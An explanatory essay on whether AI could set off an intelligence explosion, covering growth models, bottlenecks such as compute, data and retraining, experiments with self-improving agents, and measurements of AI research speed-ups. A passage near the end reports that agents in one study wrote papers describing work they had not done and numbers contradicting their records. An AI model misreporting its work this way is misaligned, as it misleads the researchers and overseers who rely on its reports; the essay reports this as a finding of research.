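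He describes a possible explosion with four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generations cannot get any shorter. If each one still brings the same percentage gain, capability grows exponentially again, but at a machine pace.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

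This makes an asymptote less likely, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff much less worrying. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast.

### What measurements can show

Growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching an asymptote, though the two are easy to confuse. If a capability measure grew by 10% in the first month and its monthly growth rate rose by ten percentage points each month, it would grow about 310-fold in a year but never reach an asymptote. Ord's test depends on how f(A) behaves all the way to infinity, so measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will reach an asymptote without strong assumptions about the equation. He still counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and recommends that companies also report their generation times.

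Small errors matter most near the threshold of r = 1. With β at 0.4, changing λ from 0.38 to 0.42 moves r from 0.95 to 1.05. In theory, the first loop fades and the second leads to an asymptote. But if the first doubling takes 4 months in both, the fading loop reaches a thousandfold gain after 43 months and the other after 38, with its asymptote 24 years away. Researchers would struggle to tell the two apart from a few years of noisy data, and the difference would hardly matter over those years. Estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1.

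The choice of scale matters less for asymptotes than for growth rates. Taking the logarithm of a measure changes the shape of the curve but cannot remove an asymptote, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening, though. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If its accuracy rises to 100%, that time becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at the tasks in question. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of any length like those in METR's tests without failing, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

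### Efficiency is not intelligence

The standard model has a related limitation. A measures efficiency, so when it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work of the same kind. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought larger gains.

Researchers have ways to include intelligence in the same number. Davidson and Houlden count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies would. This keeps the equation simple, but it requires an estimate of how many extra copies a smarter model is equivalent to. Cunningham and colleagues' measure of A also doesn't exactly match the A in L = C · A, because theirs is based on training, while the one in the equation depends on how much computing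 power a finished model needs to do its work.

Treating quality as quantity implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and splits the effect of better AI into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

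Gains in efficiency eventually run into the tasks that AI cannot do. Let H be the number of human researchers, s the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output cannot exceed:

H / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. AI that did half of the tasks at no cost would then at most double research output, because people could put all their time into the other half. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main estimate, the limit is about sixfold. At the same σ, it would be about 370-fold if AI could do 90% of the tasks. The limit rises steeply as AI learns to do more of the tasks, but not if AI only becomes more efficient at those it can already do.

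Gains in capability have a different problem, because if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. In Tadepalli's model, output can never exceed the combined labour of people and AI. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 2,000 more could do the work of at most 3,000, even if its AI could handle almost every task.

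Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency, and the lower of the two determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. The returns are:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β, where η (eta) is the percentage rise in efficiency from a 1% improvement in AI technology.
- **Capability:** λμ/((1−σ)β), where μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, again from a 1% improvement.

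If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as in the standard model. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the efficiency return is again 1.5, well above the threshold. But if σ is 0.61, μ must also be above 0.26, which means that each doubling of the technology level must eliminate at least 16% of the work that still requires people. If it eliminates only 10%, the loop eventually fades, although the standard model would predict an explosion. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency was more often the weaker of the two.

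Because the model is continuous, it also produces an asymptote whenever both returns are above 1. Ord's argument about generation time applies here too, and the conditions are better read as a test for acceleration.

Splitting research into tasks doesn't fully solve the problem with the students and Radford, either, because Tadepalli still treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more efficiently. An AI with far better judgement than any person about which experiments to run would count only as more efficient at that task, which may badly understate its effect. The model also cannot represent a company that has automated all of its research, because it always leaves some tasks for people.

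## What could hold the loop back?

A bottleneck is an input or task that limits the whole process even when everything else speeds up. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow or stop an intelligence explosion. One is diminishing returns, which the growth model already captures through r. The others are shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and steps that take a long time no matter how many researchers there are.

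### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually have to run a new algorithm to find out whether it works. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would soar while the stock of chips stayed fixed, so each researcher would have less and less computing power for testing ideas. Tadepalli leaves this problem out of his model. How much the problem matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

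Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here the inputs are labour and experimental compute, whereas Tadepalli's σ was for different research tasks. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a laboratory with more researchers and the same chips can keep speeding up, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like drivers and lorries, and extra labour helps only up to a ceiling that depends on the amount of compute. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless compute grows with them.

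In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the same condition as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they studied how AI companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. σ is the percentage by which a company increases its research compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Their 27 data points came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and covered 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, a value at which labour and compute are strong substitutes.

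That estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful however large the latest models are. But if researchers have to test ideas on models of nearly frontier size, each test needs more compute as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

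Both estimates reflect the same shift in spending from wages to compute. The price of raw compute fell relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute can substitute for labour. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If those experiments are what matters, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not easily replace it with labour.

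More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem in this second version. They reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also let the developer train a more powerful frontier model with the same chips, and researchers then have to test their ideas on models at that new level.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold, if they calculate compute prices differently.

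Even if labour and compute are complements, software progress may be able to speed up a lot before compute limits it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year's progress into 12 days. The gain would be smaller if laboratories already have far more good ideas than they can test, and there would be hardly any if σ is close to 0.

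### Can small experiments replace large ones?

If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The advantage would have to keep growing, perhaps because AI became better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

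Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models. They cite two studies of scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its training data and the compute used. The first study also shows how extrapolation can go wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using too little data for large models, and later researchers blamed this partly on the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested. The second study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, corrected the recommendation in 2022.

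In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that by 2023 this correction alone was making training 3.7 times as efficient. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the improvements in a small modern model with older methods and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for the main improvements they could not test raised the total to only about 76.

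Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes with two designs: the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, a leading design before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the lower of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the higher one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. This advantage and the correction to the scaling laws together account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the roughly 3,400-fold efficiency gain the researchers could explain.

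If they are right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms depended on growing compute and would have been slower with a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of r from this period would then be too high, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought considers whether algorithms would have improved half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r, reducing an estimate of 1.5 to 0.75, and Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

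The finding also means small tests can hide important ideas. The transformer's advantage looks modest in a tiny model, and some future improvement might even make small models worse. However, Gundlach and colleagues detected the growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million weights, which are very small by current standards. Researchers who test an idea at several small sizes may be able to spot the trend without a frontier-scale run, though this is easier in hindsight, when everyone knows which design won. The extrapolation to 2023 is also sensitive to small errors in the trend, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developed since.

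A laboratory could rank many ideas on small models, check the ranking at full scale, and see whether the match gets worse as frontier models grow. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to improve on the existing evidence.

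### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90% of the work 20 times faster. That part now takes 4.5 days instead of 90, but people still need 10 days for the rest. The whole project takes 14.5 days, so it runs 6.9 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never run more than 10 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

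Once AI is fast, automating a larger share of the work helps far more than making the AI faster. If AI did 90% of the work a thousand times faster instead of 20 times, the whole project would run only 9.9 times faster. If AI did 99% of the work at the original 20-fold speed, the project would run almost 17 times faster, and the maximum possible speedup would rise from 10-fold to 100-fold.

This arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions. Tadepalli didn't assume this in his main estimate, so his ceiling with 90% of tasks automated was about 370-fold rather than tenfold.

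The maximum speed-up also rises as automation advances. In the simple calculation, it doubles every year if the share of work that requires people halves every year. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottleneck tasks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

In a wider loop, research in one sector helps research in others. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which make it cheaper to develop software. Economic growth also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

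Because this loop includes hardware, it could also ease the shortage of compute for experiments. But factories take years to build, and six years would not be a fast takeoff. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, so it doesn't test whether some of that research will be hard to automate.

Chan and colleagues judge that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but stress that the evidence is indirect. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will limit the rest. Companies could help by recording which tasks people still do and how long they take. Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know what share of technical advances AI produces. If the tasks left to people take up a steadily smaller part of each project as models improve, the limit on the speed-up is rising, but the speed-up will soon level off if the same few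 tasks keep taking as many days as before.

### Training data

According to Chan and colleagues, the amount of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Companies can pay experts to write more examples, but experts may have little to teach an AI that is better than they are.

In maths and programming, reinforcement learning gets around this shortage because a program can check the model's attempts. This is much harder in fields like biology, where checking an answer may require a slow, expensive laboratory experiment, and the result may be ambiguous.

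Chan and colleagues think AI research is more like maths, because an AI can quickly test a change to a model and see whether it helps. This is clearly true of some research, such as checking whether a new program trains the same model faster. But testing whether a new design works at full scale may take an enormous training run, and in such cases data is short because compute is short.

Forethought argues that data bottlenecks would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Better algorithms learn more from the same data, and researchers can reuse data across experiments. Forethought is therefore less concerned about the quantity of data than about two other problems.

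The first possible limit is the quality of training data. Much of today's best data comes from human experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer. Forethought expects this to work, because checking a good answer is usually easier than finding one, but producing the examples would take more effort and compute.

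The other problem is that new ideas come without any teaching material. Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If an AI invented a replacement, models would have only its notes to learn from. People can often learn from a single paper, but language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever takes in. An AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it had invented. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". A company could address it by having AI write a large body of examples, or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer of them.

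Forethought still expects acceleration because it thinks these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the two steps might take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be much shorter than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

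The assumption of equal proportions may be wrong. If each new method were further from anything in human writing than the last, and needed more new teaching material, the delays would grow and could cancel out the acceleration. Researchers could check for this by teaching models a series of recent methods using only AI-written material and measuring whether each took more effort than the one before.

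A shortage of data could also delay the start of the explosion. Models can learn from a vast amount of code, but there are far fewer records of good researchers deciding which experiments are worth running. Forethought thinks companies may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, for instance by recording what their researchers do on their computers.

### Training runs and other delays

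Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would limit an intelligence explosion. The most important of these steps seems to be the training run, which takes months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay from retraining in two ways.

The simpler estimate starts from a rough guess that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, as in the worked example where r was 1.5. If each improved system has to be trained from scratch, doubling the overall pace also requires training runs that are half as long. The developer can achieve this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings rather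 than five, a delay of about 20%. Retraining slows the fastest takeoffs the most. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, it would now take two.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over all the research suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. Half of the compute goes into finding better algorithms and half into continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before the equations reach infinity, depending on how long the first of these AI researchers took to train.

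| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day training run | 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The bottom row also assumes that software starts out doubling more than twice as fast as in the other two rows. In the spreadsheet, retraining with a 100-day run makes the explosion take roughly three times as long, compared with only 20% longer in the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate is lower because it assumes that companies will already have shortened their training runs as research sped up. The spreadsheet doesn't assume this, so it fits a sudden breakthrough better than gradual automation.

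Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs become much shorter first, or AI improves a lot through methods that don't require a new model, such as running models more efficiently and giving them better tools. Both estimates also allow for retraining times shrinking towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely.

More chips cannot remove every delay. They let a company run more experiments side by side, but each step of a training run depends on the one before, so an experiment that requires a long sequence of steps still takes a long time. The researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other's experiments and learn from one another's results.

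In the standard growth model, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible, because no number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes. He argues that there is a limit to how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. The limit rises as they develop better ways to work in parallel, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

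In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it keeps up with the growing AI workforce, the standard results still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Replacing people with AI might raise the limit a lot at first, because copies of a model can share all their knowledge at once, but Trammell sees no reason to expect that gain to repeat.

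To measure the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time to solve it. At some team size, additional agents would mostly duplicate each other's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size changes.

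## How well can AI systems do AI research on their own?

AI systems can already find improvements to AI with very little human help, as long as a program can score each attempt. They do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what is worth trying and whether the results are good.

It also matters which part of an AI system they improve. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is the ordinary program around the model. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools, stores its notes and controls what happens after each step, such as running a test on code the model just wrote.

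An agent can rewrite its scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model) in minutes, and the new version can start work at once. But the model's weights stay the same, so the gain comes from making better use of abilities the model already has, and it will probably run out once the scaffold is good. Retraining the model is much slower but can produce abilities that no scaffold could bring out. AI can also improve the code that developers use to train models, but this doesn't make any system more capable until someone uses the code to train a successor.

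### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

More than 20 years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are extremely hard to construct, according to Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) instead runs tests to judge whether its changes help.

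One self-improving system starts with a simple coding agent and keeps an archive of the agents it has produced. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, has that agent rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. The system adds versions that still work to the archive and discards the rest. Because it can return to any agent in the archive, one bad change doesn't end the search.

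Coding agents that modified their own scaffold, the software around the model, raised their success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, from 20% to 50%. They gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to generate several solutions and choose among them. The underlying model didn't change, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. Newer models have since passed 50% with very simple scaffolds, which suggests that better models can replace much of this work.

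The agents probably also became somewhat better at improving themselves. Rewriting an agent is a programming task, and the full system outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the changes. But the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed, and skill at fixing bugs may not carry over to designing agents.

Later systems address both problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, a measure called metaproductivity. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can still become a parent if its descendants do well. Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). All three systems still modify the software around the model.

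### Better training code and chips

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar search to other people's programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for new proposals.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power on average, and simplified a circuit for a future AI chip.

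AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so making Gemini cheaper to train helps to build AlphaEvolve's successor. But a 1% saving hardly affects how good that successor will be at finding further savings. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of this feedback loop took months.

### Automated experiments on training

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a much simpler loop in 2026. An agent edits the training code for a small transformer, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a larger model than the one used in the search. Together, they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

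The agent improved the code used to train a small model, and so improved that model's weights. The agent's own abilities stayed the same, and the small model was far too weak to take over the research. A five-minute test can also miss ideas whose benefits appear only at larger scale, as much of the transformer's advantage did.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar experiments in which agents beat human experts. The company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search for faster ways to train a GPT-2-level model. Another company, Weco, has a system called AIDE2 that works on improving the automated experiment loop itself. It changes the loop's tools and instructions, tests the changes on separate benchmarks, and keeps those that score better.

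Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, published in April 2026, worked on the AI safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A method scores 0% if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

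Two human researchers reached 23% in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 97% after five more days. Their best method also scored 94% on maths problems but only 47% on programming. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems, the method made no statistically significant difference. The agents had found a better way to train a small model on a particular test, but their own weights and research skill had not changed.

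In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of Luna, a smaller commercial model, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. This is closer to one model building another, but it isn't clear from "helped" how much of the work people still did. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention Sol's role.

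None of these experiments shows improvements that keep making the next ones larger or quicker to find. To test for that, researchers could give the original system and the improved one the same budget and a new set of things to improve. Self-improvement would be compounding if the improved system found more improvements than the original, and its own successor found more still.

People also chose the targets and the scores. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that today's models could not on their own break a goal such as "develop a superintelligence" into smaller tasks. He considers verification the main gap, since an AI that can't check whether its latest change is good may get stuck after one round.

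### Papers that pass peer review

Writing a research paper tests more of the research process. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, comes up with an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Sakana AI introduced it in 2024 and published results from an upgraded version in *Nature* in March 2026, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The team had submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

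Workshops have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of another conference, ACL, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Both systems produced papers about AI rather than better versions of themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues also consider peer review a weak test. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

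### Open-ended research problems

Kirgis and colleagues designed what they call shadow evaluations, and published the first results in August 2026. They asked AI agents to answer the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as a conference submission.

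One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of neural network no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for chips, and full internet access. The reviewers rejected both papers.

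| Criterion | Chatbot personality | Data-change detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faulty cloud machines and reviewed the literature without getting stuck. The team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered this question had expected the agents to end up in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The group had put the chance of a paper earning at least a weak acceptance at 30%.

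The agents' early ideas were also sensible and resembled the original authors' first attempts, but the agents struggled once those ideas ran into difficulty. One agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring, but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the argument "a huge leap".

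An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs, which would make open-ended research more like a checkable task. Their data can't show whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

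The researchers also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study failures in earlier trial runs and then improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems. A model that can rewrite a scaffold to raise a benchmark score might still be unable to improve one when the fault is poor judgement.

The study is small, and its reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves, and were co-authors of the study. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The agents had six days, much less time than the original authors had, but lack of time doesn't explain why the agents gave up on their ideas so early.

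To check whether the scaffold was at fault, the team repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. That agent did better in that it found a real dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made no original contribution. The team plans to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Anthropic has limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so tests of the public version may understate what the company can use internally.

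How much these failures matter for takeoff depends on how AI progress happens. If it comes mostly from raising well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a lot even if they can't write a good NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

### What newer models can do

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, which cover both checkable and open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the checkable tasks, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

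That is faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a normal working week. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The measurements were already becoming imprecise. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

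METR also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

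The companies' own tests show a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models less successful on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from ECI scores rather than from direct tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but they would have to be very wrong for the gap to disappear.

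Some of the failures are in engineering. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging usually has a clear test of success, so poor judgement about what is worth studying can't fully explain the failures.

Epoch AI has tested even newer models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores. Epoch AI has also built InnovationEval to test whether AI can automate AI research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence that it can't.

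Agents can also produce convincing papers about work they haven't done. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine leading agents by having each write 15 follow-up papers on unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories, in fields including machine learning for science. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such deception in their two final papers. Their main agents had instructions to double-check their assistants' work, and caught five false or misleading results before these reached the papers.

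There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving too. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed or which next step was worth taking. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention another analysis's claim that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. In their own political science test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

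Choosing between ideas supplied by someone else may be easier for AI than finding a good question or recognising a dead end. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That date is better supported for work that is easy to check, where there are years of measurements. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

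## How much is AI speeding up AI progress today?

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they were before late 2025, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. METR made this estimate in November 2026, and other researchers dispute how much of the speedup is due to AI.

Researcher uplift is how many times more productive researchers are with AI than without it. It is normally larger than the speedup in AI progress, because progress also depends on chips, and making researchers faster doesn't provide more chips. Much of the published evidence is about uplift, or only about how much code AI writes.

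### Trials with programmers

The best-designed test of uplift is badly out of date. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

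The trial is weak evidence about current models. But the programmers were wrong even about whether AI helped or hurt, which is a reason to be careful with later estimates based on researchers' self-reports.

METR tried to measure the effect again in late 2025, but many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. AI now seemed to make returning programmers 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, both with wide margins of error. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse to work without it, so these figures may well be too low. METR thinks AI was helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

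### What the companies report

Anthropic reported that AI was writing more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. AI may write longer code that does the same job, and programmers can split one change into several. When code is easier to write, people write programs they would not have bothered with before. Writing code is also only part of AI research.

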